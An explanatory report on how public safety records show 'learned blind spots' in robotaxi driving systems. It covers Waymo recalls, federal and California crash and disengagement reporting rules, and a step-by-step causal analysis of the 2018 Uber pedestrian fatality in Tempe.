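# What public robotaxi safety records reveal about learned blind spots

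## How a robotaxi decides, and what a learned blind spot is

A robotaxi is a taxi that drives with no person at the wheel. Its automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that does all the driving. Many times a second, the ADS uses sensor data to work out what is around the car and picks a path. A company that finds a safety defect in its ADS must file a recall report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. The fix is often a software update that needs no garage visit, but the company must still describe the defect and the events that led to the recall.

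Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, filed two such reports a couple of months apart in 2026. The first, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), describes an empty car that detected floodwater it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. The second, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), describes cars in Phoenix that did not recognise ramp-closure signs and drove past them into freeway construction zones. In both cases cars went where they should not have, but the software detected the floodwater and responded badly to it, whereas it never registered the warning from the closure signs.

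So for any failure, we need to find out which part of the system failed and whether testing before deployment could have shown it. The repair depends on which part failed. Training a system to recognise more signs of water won't help a car that detects the water and keeps driving.

### Where robotaxis may drive, and who operates them

SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. Robotaxis are Level 4, which means the system handles all of the driving without human help, including a safe stop when something breaks, but only in certain areas or conditions. NHTSA classifies Levels 1 and 2 as driver assistance and Levels 3 to 5 as automated driving systems. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) uses the term "autonomous vehicle" for the same three levels. A system that needs a driver's constant supervision therefore counts as driver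 assistance, even if it can steer a car across a whole city.

The "certain areas or conditions" are called the operational design domain: the roads, speeds, weather and times in which an ADS is approved to drive. The California Code of Regulations lists geographic area, roadway type and speed range among its elements. A company's quickest remedy is to shrink this domain, which it can do overnight, but this stops the failures without repairing their cause. Waymo first responded to the flood by keeping its cars away from faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. It had also allowed freeway trips in five of its 13 operating areas until a California ban in November 2026 led it to pause them everywhere, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026) in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*.

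Waymo is the largest American robotaxi operator. Its latest recalls, in late November 2026, appear to cover its whole driverless fleet of 4,488 vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The company wants 20,000 vehicles by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). In California alone, it completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in September 2026, about 51,000 a day, according to state figures (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). It serves 15 metropolitan areas by one count (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*), though other counts differ, presumably because they draw the boundaries differently.

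Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025, and Amazon's Zoox opened to the public in Las Vegas that September. Baidu's Apollo Go, Pony.ai and WeRide grew in China, outside NHTSA's jurisdiction. Important records also come from Uber, which sold its self-driving unit in 2020, and Cruise, whose owner, General Motors, stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024.

### A cyclist and a parked van

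Suppose a robotaxi is driving down a city street at 30 miles per hour, about 13 metres per second. A cyclist 25 metres ahead is riding near the kerb at 5 metres per second, and a parked van blocks the cyclist's way. The gap closes at about 8 metres per second, so the car will draw level with the cyclist in about three seconds. Before then, the cyclist will probably swing out into the car's lane.

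The car first senses the scene through cameras, lidar and radar. Cameras pick up colour and fine detail, such as the van's hazard lights or the cyclist's outstretched arm. Lidar measures distance and shape by timing the reflections of laser pulses. Radar sends out radio waves and measures speed well, even in the dark and in most bad weather. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) catalogues the weaknesses of each. Glare and poor light degrade camera images, fog and rain scatter laser light, and radar echoes that bounce off several surfaces can register as objects that aren't there. Combining the three sensors compensates for many of these weaknesses.

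Perception turns the sensor data into a description of objects, signs, signals and road surface. Here the description should include a stationary van and a moving cyclist, each with a position and speed. Prediction estimates what the other road users will do next. The cyclist might steer around the van or brake and wait behind it. A good system considers both possibilities and assigns a likelihood to each. Planning chooses the car's path and speed. The car could slow down and stay behind the cyclist, or move over and pass with a wide gap if the oncoming lane is clear. Control converts the chosen path into steering, braking and acceleration.

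Delay at an early step uses up time that the later steps need. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) presents a probabilistic model in which a system can detect a hazard in time, detect it late or overlook it. For a car moving at less than 15 metres per second between intersections, the rate used in the model implies that a hazard stays overlooked for 1.6 seconds on average before the system detects it or the car crashes. That would be more than half of the three seconds available here.

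Waymo also stores detailed maps on board and treats them as another input alongside the sensor data, a "prior" in the statistical sense, according to its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). The map can provide the lane edges and the position of a bike lane before the cameras have a clear view of them, but it can't show the van or the cyclist.

People can take part in a driverless vehicle's decisions through remote assistance, which is information or advice that a person elsewhere gives to the vehicle. If the van had stopped in the middle of the lane, the car might halt and send a question to a remote agent. The agent answers, but the ADS still does the driving. According to Hubbard, Waymo's cars made 161,824 such stops in California in the third quarter of 2026, or about 4 for every 100 rides. A wrong answer can also cause a failure. The National Transportation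 Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, describes such a case in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). In January 2026, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus and sent a remote agent a question about whether the bus had its signals on. The agent replied "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

### Which parts come from training

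Engineers used to write much of this by hand. A programmer would decide, for instance, that the software should record a vehicle's type, speed and whether a turn signal was on, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. Separate modules detected pedestrians, tracked cars and read traffic lights.

In Waymo's current design, most of the steps from sensor data to driving plan are learned through training. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a "sensor fusion encoder" that quickly combines camera, lidar and radar data to identify objects. A slower vision-language model, trained using Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes such as a burning vehicle beside a clear lane. Both feed a "world decoder", which predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's own path. A separate validation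 layer, which also uses AI, then checks each proposed path against physical limits and traffic law.

Prediction and planning are thus no longer clearly separate programs. A diagram in *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) shows the same decoder producing both the forecasts for other road users and the car's own driving actions. Wayve and Tesla say their systems go further, with one network handling the whole task. Such designs are usually called "end-to-end", although Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov has pointed out that the term properly describes a way of training, in which error signals from the final output flow back through every component. A system with several modules can be trained that way too.

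Training like this addresses two weaknesses of the older pipeline. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) explains that perception errors carry through to planning, and *Continuous Actions from Discrete Minds* (2026) criticizes the way each module pursues its own objective. The drawback is that failures can be harder to diagnose. Waymo's engineers can compare the encoder's list of objects with what was really in the street. With a single network that produces no such list, they would know only that the car failed to give way. Even Waymo's list can't always identify the cause, because the encoder also passes learned numerical descriptions to the decoder. A cyclist could appear on the list while the numbers that represent the cyclist's posture or intention are poor. Whether to call that a failure of perception or of prediction is partly a matter of convention.

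### Three places to fail

The older vocabulary is still useful for sorting failures, even where the software no longer has matching parts. In a **perception gap**, the system fails to detect something that matters or misidentifies it, for example by missing the cyclist or taking them for part of the van. In a **prediction error**, it detects the object but misjudges its movement or intention, for example by expecting the cyclist to wait behind the van. In a **policy error**, it has adequate information but chooses the wrong action, for example by squeezing past a cyclist it expects to swerve.

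Popov and colleagues use a coarser division. In their model, an accident requires a hazard on the road and a failure to respond to it. That failure can come from perception or from a "driving policy" that responds badly even when perception is perfect. The model also allows for overlooked hazards that resolve themselves. For example, a cyclist the car never detected may happen to stop, so the car passes without incident and no crash report records the perception failure.

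Companies do not always say which type of failure occurred. Waymo attributed the freeway recall to wrongly prioritizing the avoidance of other hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone", which could mean a policy error, a perception gap or both.

### What makes a blind spot a learned one

Those three terms describe where a failure occurs between sensing and action. A learned blind spot is a class of situations that a trained system repeatedly mishandles because its data, training or objectives did not cover it properly. The term describes the cause of a failure, so any of the three kinds can be an instance of one.

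The idea goes back to *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018), which uses the running example of a driving simulator that contains no emergency vehicles. A system trained there will confidently keep driving when a real ambulance approaches, because it cannot tell a street with an ambulance from one without. More practice in the same simulator cannot help. In the paper's formal definition, the system may represent several real situations *r* as the same situation *s*, and it takes the same learned action π(*s*) in all of them. Then *s* is a blind spot if π(*s*) is unacceptable in at least one such *r*.

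Under this definition, a test can prove a blind spot with one reliable observation of an unacceptable action, but no number of good outcomes can rule one out, because the action may still be unacceptable for an untried *r*. Ramakrishnan and colleagues also assume that blind spots are not random but correlate with features the system can observe, such as a vehicle's size or colour. If that holds, a few failures can indicate where others will occur.

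Their paper covers blind spots caused by missing features. The broader definition also includes those caused by training that rewarded the wrong thing, such as making progress over staying out of a closed lane.

Plenty of failures look like this from outside and have other causes. The cyclist scene can illustrate them.

| Cause | In the cyclist scene | How to tell it from a learned blind spot |
|---|---|---|
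| Sensor limit | The van hides the cyclist from every sensor | No amount of training could recover the missing data |
| Broken part | A weak laser thins out the lidar reflections from the cyclist | The trouble follows one vehicle and ends with a repair |
| Stale map | The map shows a bike lane that the city has removed | The trouble stays in one place and ends with a map update |
| Hand-written rule | A programmer set the passing gap too small | Engineers can find the rule and change it without retraining |
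| One-off mistake | The system misidentifies the cyclist once | Similar scenes do not bring the mistake back |

The safety standard ISO 26262 covers faults, where a component malfunctions. ISO 21448 covers "functional insufficiencies", where everything works as built and the result is still unsafe. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) explains that ISO 21448 expressly does not treat insufficiencies as faults, because they need different countermeasures. Learned blind spots fall under ISO 21448, as do the physical limits of sensors. Recall reports use the term "defect" for both faults and insufficiencies.

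Hand-written rules are the hardest for outsiders to distinguish from learned behavior. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), about cars that set off again before a school bus had finished loading, Waymo mentioned features it had "designed" to avoid holding up priority vehicles. Readers can't tell from that word whether a feature was a line of code or a goal that engineers set for training, since it might describe either.

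### The evidence a blind spot needs

A single failure is weak evidence of a learned blind spot, because a system that errs at random will also fail sometimes. *A Bayesian Approach to Identifying Representational Errors* (2021) simulated a colour-blind agent that confused red with green, then used a statistical model to infer the agent's blind spots from its behaviour. When the agent also made many random mistakes (30% noise), a version of the model that did not account for randomness inferred blind spots the agent did not have.

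A blind spot, then, has to show up repeatedly across vehicles that run the same software under similar conditions. With full driving logs, researchers could group failures automatically. *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (2025) describes a method, but its test on road driving used 1,500 dashcam videos from cars with human drivers because no failure logs from autonomous vehicles were public. Without those logs, outsiders mostly have to count events in short official filings.

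The ramp closures come close to meeting the standard. Waymo reported five events in Phoenix on a single day in April 2026, and seven cars entering closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area on a day in May. Separate broken parts or random errors are unlikely to produce clusters like these. But a learned blind spot is not the only possible explanation, because every car in a fleet also shares the same maps and hand-written rules. The Phoenix closures were planned in advance, so a better map might have kept the cars out even if they didn't recognise the signs. The number of places also matters, not just the number of cars. If all seven Bay Area cars met the same row of cones, they are evidence of failure in only one situation. The evidence of repetition is even weaker for the flood. Waymo's chronology lists one event, and the case for a pattern depends on the company's own judgement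 that all 3,791 vehicles in the recall had the defect.

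## Finding and reading the public records

No single public file gives a full account of a robotaxi failure. The same event can appear in a federal crash database, a California filing, a recall report and an investigation, each created under a different rule. These rules determine which failures become public. In most of these records, the company whose car failed wrote the description of what happened.

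The crash reports are the best place to start, because they come out first and later documents cite them by number.

### Federal crash reports

Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving. The current version, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on June 16, 2025 and lasts until April 2028. It requires the manufacturers and operators on an attached list to report a crash on a public road if the automated driving system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, even if a test driver took over at the last moment.

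A company must report a crash within five days if anyone dies or goes to hospital, a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user, an air bag deploys, or a vehicle needs a tow. It has until the 15th of the next month to report a lesser crash, and must do so if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000 or if its car was the only vehicle involved or struck something. It can therefore leave out a light bump from another driver if the damage is likely to be $1,000 or less. The 2025 amendment introduced the threshold, so a drop in reports after June 2025 doesn't necessarily mean fewer crashes.

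The order is otherwise broad. A robotaxi can be "involved" in a crash without touching anything, if someone alleges that its braking or steering contributed. A news story or lawsuit triggers the duty to report, even if the company hasn't verified the facts.

NHTSA publishes the reports as a spreadsheet. Its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* describes the fields, which include the company, the vehicle, the month, the type of road, what the car collided with and whether police investigated. A "Same Incident ID" links reports on the same crash. No field records what the ADS detected, predicted or was trying to do. That information can appear only in the narrative, a free-text account by the company. For a serious crash, the company writes the first version within days. It must update the narrative if it receives new information, but it isn't required to look for any.

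Companies can ask NHTSA to withhold three fields as confidential business information: the version of the automation system, whether the car was inside its operational design domain, and the narrative. These three fields help most in finding a cause. Without the version, for instance, a reader can't tell whether two cars that failed in the same way were running the same system.

Tesla withheld every crash narrative for most of a year, then released all 17 in May 2026. It was the only ADS operator to withhold them all, according to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes*. The narratives showed that at least two of the crashes happened while a person was driving the car remotely, as Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reported. Such crashes are poor evidence about the ADS, though earlier trouble with the ADS may have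 led someone to take over. Tesla has since filed four more reports, including one on another remote operator collision (Walford, 2026, in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*). The order still allows confidentiality claims, so operators could withhold later narratives.

### California's crash and disengagement filings

California used to have its own crash form. Under the California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Collisions*, a company with a testing permit had 10 days to report any collision that damaged property or hurt someone. On April 28, 2026, the state adopted rules that replaced the form with a copy of the federal report, due on the federal timetable. The new requirement applies to every type of permit and would remain in force if the federal order were repealed, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous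 Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

After the change, a company no longer has to report a $500 bump from behind during testing, because it falls below the federal threshold. But the California DMV requires the "full content" of the federal report, which suggests that it receives narratives that NHTSA keeps from the public. It can also demand data from the 30 seconds before a collision: the distance and speed of whatever was in the car's path, the braking and steering commands, and camera footage that shows which objects the system was tracking. These data are close to ideal for telling a perception gap from a policy error. If they showed that the system was tracking a cyclist but issued no braking command, for example, they would rule out a complete failure to detect the cyclist. However, the rule does not commit the department to publishing the data.

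For years the best-known California records were the disengagement reports. A disengagement is a switch from automated to manual control during testing. Companies with testing permits had to file a yearly summary of their disengagements and the reasons for them. Journalists and companies often ranked developers by miles driven per disengagement.

Rankings based on disengagements were never good evidence of safety. Under the old definition, a disengagement counted if the technology failed or if safe operation required the test driver to take over. The second condition depends on a company's instructions to its drivers. One company might tell them to take over near every school bus, while another lets the car continue unless a collision looks likely. The first would report many more disengagements even if the software were identical. A takeover also prevents anyone from seeing on the road whether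 the car would have stopped by itself. And a company can improve its figures by testing on easier streets.

Even official descriptions of the old rule differ. The California State Assembly gives the definition above, with its two safety conditions, while California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* describes a duty to report any deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones. If the regulator and the legislature read the rule differently, companies probably did too. Disengagement reports also left out commercial service, because California DMV never required them for driving under a deployment permit, the kind Waymo holds for its paid rides.

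The 2026 rules abolished these reports, which the department said "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Companies that test with a driver must instead file monthly reports on "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failures", meaning cases where a test driver took over because a malfunction or degradation kept the ADS from driving reliably. Each entry has a time, coordinates and a plain-language cause under headings such as software, weather or construction. A company must report a failure even if its simulations predict no harm, so it can't use simulations to filter the figures. The requirement began 120 days after the rules took effect, around late August 2026.

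The new measure may be worse in one respect for finding learned blind spots. If a car drove confidently past a ramp-closure sign and the test driver took over, the old rule would have covered it. The new one covers it only if the company reads "malfunction" to include such an error, which isn't a malfunction in the ordinary sense.

Hard-braking reports look more promising. During testing, companies must now report braking harder than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, if it cuts the car's speed by 3 metres per second or more on a road with a limit of at least 35 miles per hour. The report includes the type of object the system perceived as the reason to brake, so it is one of the few routine filings with direct information about perception. Repeated hard braking for "pedestrians" on a stretch of road with no pavement would strongly suggest that the system was detecting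 people who weren't there.

### Recall reports

A company must file a recall report within five working days of deciding that a defect exists. A defect can be reported without a crash, so these reports cover some failures that the crash database misses. California now requires a copy on the same day, under its DMV's *Order to Adopt*.

The form suits a faulty air bag better than a trained driving system. Waymo's report on freeway construction zones, which NHTSA published as recall 26E035, opens with the number of vehicles, 3,871, and an estimate that 100% of them have the defect. The percentage means only that Waymo considered every car with driverless freeway capability to be affected, and it isn't a failure rate. The safety-risk field contains one generic sentence about a higher chance of collisions.

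Companies often leave the next field, "Description of the cause", empty, and Waymo did so here. The fields for warning signs and the component's maker are also empty.

The defect description is more helpful, but its "and/or" means the cause could be a perception gap, a policy error or both. In the chronology, Waymo mentioned only the failure to recognise the signs for Phoenix, which is a perception gap. It repeated the "and/or" for the Bay Area cars, which had driven between the cones of a closed lane, so the cause is unclear mainly for those cars.

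The chronology is also incomplete. Waymo restricted freeway driving in May "until the root causes could be identified and appropriately addressed", but the report doesn't include those root causes. Waymo based its decision on "these and other events", and the other events are also missing from the report.

The remedy is the last source of clues. Waymo changed the software to recognise construction zones better, to give them more priority over other freeway hazards, and to slow down whenever the car detects that it may be in one. The first change addresses perception and the second addresses policy. The third seems intended for cases where the software is still uncertain, because it applies even when a construction zone is only a possibility. Waymo also made operational changes to keep cars out of closures planned in advance, which is consistent with a map problem in Phoenix. The update also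 improved the response to emergency vehicles in construction zones, although no event in the chronology involves an emergency vehicle. One of the unlisted events may have involved one, or Waymo may have made the change as a precaution.

A remedy is weaker evidence than a stated cause. A company that doesn't know which of two things went wrong may sensibly fix both.

Recall reports can also change after publication. The published freeway report is dated July 2, 2026 and mentions work that ended on June 29, but Waymo decided on the recall on June 8, so the report is presumably an amended version of an earlier filing. In its acknowledgement letter for the flood recall, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA noted that Waymo's weather limits and map updates were only an interim remedy and required the company to describe the permanent one later in an amended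 report. NHTSA also required eight quarterly progress reports and three annual ones. The amended flood report could reveal more about the cause than the original.

### Federal investigations

NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation usually starts with a preliminary evaluation to decide whether there may be a safety defect. If the concern persists, the office can move to an engineering analysis, a more detailed technical study. A recall query examines whether an earlier recall was adequate. During any of these, the office can send an information request, a letter with detailed questions that the company must answer. An audit query instead checks whether a company has met its legal duties. NHTSA opened one in September 2026 on how Tesla certified its Cybercab, a car with no steering wheel or pedals (NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026)).

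The opening document is only a page or two long, and its "Prompted By" field shows what led NHTSA to investigate. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) lists a Standing General Order report by number. A Waymo car had hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV in Santa Monica on January 23, 2026, causing what Waymo reported as minor injuries. Waymo told NHTSA that day and filed the formal report on January 28, the day NHTSA opened the evaluation. NHTSA set out to examine whether the car had been cautious enough near a school at drop-off time, whether it had kept to the speed limit, and how it behaved after the impact. Those questions are mostly about policy, and they reflect what NHTSA suspected before it had examined the evidence, so they are not findings.

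Answers to information requests can be much more detailed, but companies may ask to keep them confidential. In March 2026, NHTSA requested data from Tesla on eight crashes it had already reported under the order. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026), dated six days later, Tesla asked to keep confidential everything in its reply that it had marked as business information. Releasing the narratives in May therefore did not necessarily make the engineering data behind them public.

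When NHTSA ends an investigation, it explains why in a closing document. The reasons often refer to a recall. In August 2024, for example, the agency closed its investigation into hard braking by Cruise's cars after a software recall.

The best public evidence about cause generally comes from the NTSB. It chooses its own cases and doesn't need a crash to open one, as its school bus investigation shows. It usually publishes a short preliminary report first. Much later, it releases a public docket of evidence, such as interviews and data analyses, and a final report with a probable cause. The company helps supply the facts, but the NTSB writes the analysis. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, the final report included a timeline of how the system had classified her in the seconds before impact. Crash reports and recall reports don't routinely include anything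 like that. However, the NTSB takes on few cases and often needs a year or more to finish one.

### State permit orders

Companies need state permits to test and deploy robotaxis in California. Until 2026, the DMV's only formal penalties were suspending or revoking those permits. It can now also impose narrower restrictions on fleet size, hours, weather or type of road, such as a freeway ban. It normally gives 30 days' notice before acting against a deployment permit, but it can act immediately if it finds an imminent hazard or if the company has misrepresented safety information.

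A permit order is good evidence that a regulator considered a risk serious, but it reveals little about why the car failed. In October 2021, one of Pony.ai's test cars hit a centre divider and a traffic sign, and the DMV withdrew the company's permit for driverless testing. The federal recall revealed the cause. According to the California State Assembly, a diagnostic function had mistaken a harmless rounding discrepancy for an error in the car's location and shut the ADS down, and the car crashed within 2.5 seconds. That was a programming error, so it would be wrong to count the crash as a learned blind spot.

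To get a restriction lifted, a company must submit data on how it has addressed the deficiencies. An investigator should look for that submission as well as the order. But the submission may be incomplete. Cruise, for example, lost its permits in 2023 after regulators concluded that it had not fully disclosed how its car dragged a pedestrian.

### Failures that never become crash reports

Most failures cause no injury or damage, so a robotaxi that drives through a flood, blocks a fire engine or passes a stopped school bus may not appear in the crash data. Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026) reports that in July 2026 NHTSA's head told companies to deal quickly with a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency vehicles. Someone who read only crash reports would be unlikely to find that pattern.

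California's new rules close part of this gap. Companies must report "vehicle immobilizations", in which a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and can't continue until a person drives or retrieves it. They must also state whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle or stopped on rail tracks. Before this, the DMV learned of such stops from social media and the news. The definition is still narrow. When a power cut knocked out San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025, Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Any car that eventually drove off under its own control would apparently not count as immobilized, however long it had been stopped.

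Police can also issue a notice of noncompliance when a robotaxi breaks a traffic law. The company must send the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer considered the driving dangerous. But police don't have to send the DMV a copy, so it may have no way of knowing if the company fails to forward a notice.

Almost all of the records depend on companies in this way. Companies face penalties for false or missing federal crash reports, currently up to $27,874 per violation per day. These penalties presumably discourage outright lies, but they do less to discourage vague narratives.

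Outside evidence is therefore most valuable where the company has no duty to report. School buses in Austin, Texas, carry cameras that film any vehicle passing an extended stop arm, whether or not Waymo thinks the incident is worth reporting. When NHTSA opened its investigation of Waymo's behaviour around school buses in October 2025, the file listed one incident, from a media report, and none from the manufacturer (NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025)). A month later, Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter from the school district to Waymo that is now in NHTSA's files, reported 19 illegal passes by Waymo vehicles in that district alone since the start of the school year.

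The bus cameras can show that a failure happened and kept happening, but not whether the car missed the stop arm or detected it and went anyway. They also provide little information about cities whose buses have no cameras, so a cluster of reports in Austin may partly reflect better observation there. San Francisco's emergency-call records, which the city used in 2023 to document stalled robotaxis, also depend on someone noticing the problem, and many stops happened late at night when few people were around.

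### Records in China and Europe

Public records are sparser outside the United States. China's market regulator publishes recall notices, including ones for software, but robotaxi companies report crashes to the authorities that supervise their trials. China has no national public database of individual crashes like NHTSA's, so someone investigating a failure in Wuhan may have little more than news reports and passengers' videos. The European Union's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles require manufacturers to report safety-relevant events to the authorities that approve the vehicles, but there is no public file on each event there either. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for independent inspectors to investigate incidents, a role closer to the NTSB's.

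### A checklist for one event

1. Write down the date, time, place, company and, if known, the generation of the ADS. News reports and videos are fine for this step.
2. Search NHTSA's crash data by company, month and city. Use the Same Incident ID to find related reports, and compare the first version with the latest. Note any redactions.
3. Establish who was driving: the ADS, a person in the car or a person elsewhere.
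4. For an event in California, look for the DMV's crash, braking, system-failure and immobilization reports and any notice of noncompliance. Request them if the department hasn't posted them. Check the Public Utilities Commission too, since its separate requirements for robotaxis still apply, as Inside Global Tech notes.
5. Search the company's recall reports for the event's date. Read the defect description, chronology and remedy together, and save every amended version and NHTSA's acknowledgement letter.
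6. Find any NHTSA investigation, starting with what prompted it. Then read the information requests, the company's replies and the closing document.
7. Check whether the NTSB has opened a case. If it has, read the docket as well as the report.
8. Look for permit orders and for whatever the company submitted to have them lifted.
9. Collect evidence that the company didn't produce, such as bus cameras, emergency-call logs, police reports and court filings.
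10. Put everything on one timeline. Beside each fact, note who reported it and whether it rests on sensor data, an eyewitness or the company's own summary. Leave a visible blank wherever the records don't establish what the car detected, predicted or decided.

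## Working out which part of the system failed

Most timelines built from public records have too many gaps to show which part of a system failed. Two crashes are documented in enough detail to try out a procedure for finding the cause. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, and in October 2023 a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and then dragged her along the road. In both cases investigators published what the car detected, predicted and did, timed in places to a hundredth of a second.

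### The procedure

Set the moment of impact to zero and place every other event before or after it. Then decide which outcome needs explaining. "The crash" is often too vague, because a car can hit someone and then do something else that makes the injuries worse, and the two harms may have different causes. For each outcome, ask:

1. What could the sensors have detected, given their range, the light and anything in the way?
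2. What did the system detect, and when?
3. How did it classify what it detected?
4. What movement did it predict?
5. What action did it choose, and did the car carry that action out?

The earliest error may not have caused the outcome, because a driving system makes small errors all the time and later steps compensate for many of them. Investigators can test each error separately by asking whether the outcome would still have occurred if the system had got that step right and everything else had stayed the same. If it would not have, the error was a necessary cause.

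A crash can have several necessary causes. If crash O happens only when errors A, B and C all happen (O = A ∧ B ∧ C), correcting any one of them prevents it, so logically A is no more a cause than B. Correcting one error at a time can also miss a cause. If A and B both happened and either would have been enough (O = A ∨ B), correcting only one changes nothing, so both look harmless. When no single correction prevents the crash, investigators can test corrections in pairs.

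Each answer then needs a confidence grade. It is "stated" if the record gives it outright, "inferred from the remedy" if the only evidence is that the company later changed that part of the system, and "unknown" otherwise. Each step is graded separately, rather than the crash as a whole. In Waymo's freeway recall, for instance, the failure to recognise ramp-closure signs in Phoenix is stated, but the remedy is the main clue to what went wrong at the cones in the Bay Area. A stated answer can still be wrong, so it helps to note who made the statement and whether independent data support it.

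### Tempe, March 2018

The Uber car was a modified Volvo XC90 on a test loop, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). It was driving itself at about 44 mph with an operator behind the wheel. At 9:58 p.m., a 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk. The car hit her at 39 mph, and she died.

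The sensors could detect her easily. Radar picked her up 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 350 feet away, and nothing blocked the view. The dashcam video alone is misleading, because she becomes visible in it only about two seconds before impact. Investigators who went to the site at the same time of night found that people could see considerably further than the video shows.

What the system made of her is less straightforward. The table condenses the data that the ADS recorded.

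| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Static | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between static and along the left lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | None |
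| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's lane | Suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's lane | Sounds an alert and plans a gentle slowdown |

The system predicted an object's path from the usual goal of that type of object and the places where it had already tracked the object. When it changed an object's classification, it discarded the tracking history. After each change, it therefore treated a woman who was walking steadily across the road as a new object with no history of movement. The system assigned no goal to objects classified as "other", so it treated them as static and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's way. When it classified her as a "vehicle" or "bicycle" for more than an instant, it predicted that she would travel along her lane like other traffic. Neither prediction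 put her in the car's path.

The system also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still predict a crossing path from a pedestrian's measured speed, but only if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one.

The last failure was in the braking. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required deceleration above 7 metres per second squared, or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, the system suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or until the operator took over. It did not alert the operator when the delay began. Uber added the delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. After the delay, the car would brake as hard as permitted if that could still prevent a collision. Otherwise it would sound an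 alert and slow gently, rather than brake hard to soften the impact.

This one crash involved a perception gap, a prediction error and a policy error. The next step is to correct them one at a time.

If the system had classified her correctly and consistently, it could have used her speed to predict that she would cross, which would probably have prevented the collision. Keeping her tracking history might also have prevented it, but this is less certain because the system would still have combined that history with its assumption that vehicles and bicycles follow their lanes.

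The missing jaywalking goal is harder to judge because the NTSB gives two slightly different accounts. In one passage, it says the system didn't classify her as a pedestrian because there was no crosswalk and the design didn't consider jaywalkers. In its analysis, it treats the classification failure and the missing goal as separate limitations, and describes a system that could identify pedestrians but didn't assign them a goal of crossing mid-block. If the second account is right, adding the goal alone would not have helped, because the system would have assigned it only to a pedestrian and it never identified her as one.

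Removing the one-second delay probably would not have prevented the collision either. When the delay began, the car was about 22 metres from the pedestrian and travelling at 43 mph. A rough calculation from the NTSB's figures suggests that braking at once, within Uber's limits, would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to between 30 and 35 mph. The reduction is small because Uber limited how quickly the braking could build up. After the crash, Uber raised that limit from 5 to 20 metres per second cubed, which would have brought the impact speed down to the low 20s. That difference could decide whether a pedestrian lives, so the delay and the braking limits may have been necessary causes of her death, though not of the collision.

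Uber also reran the crash in simulation with its software from September 2018. The new version classified her correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact and started braking more than 4 seconds before it. This is good evidence that the new software as a whole would have prevented the crash, but we can't infer much about any one part because Uber had changed both path prediction and emergency braking. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, an earlier factual report on the crash, also mentions unspecified "other changes". And since the new version identified her as a pedestrian from the start, the rerun can't show whether keeping the tracking history would have been enough with the old classifier.

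The operator was supposed to catch failures like these, but she had been streaming a video on her phone for the whole trip. She looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up about one second before. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start responding. Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking during automated driving, partly because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies. About five months before the crash, Uber had stopped putting a second operator in the car.

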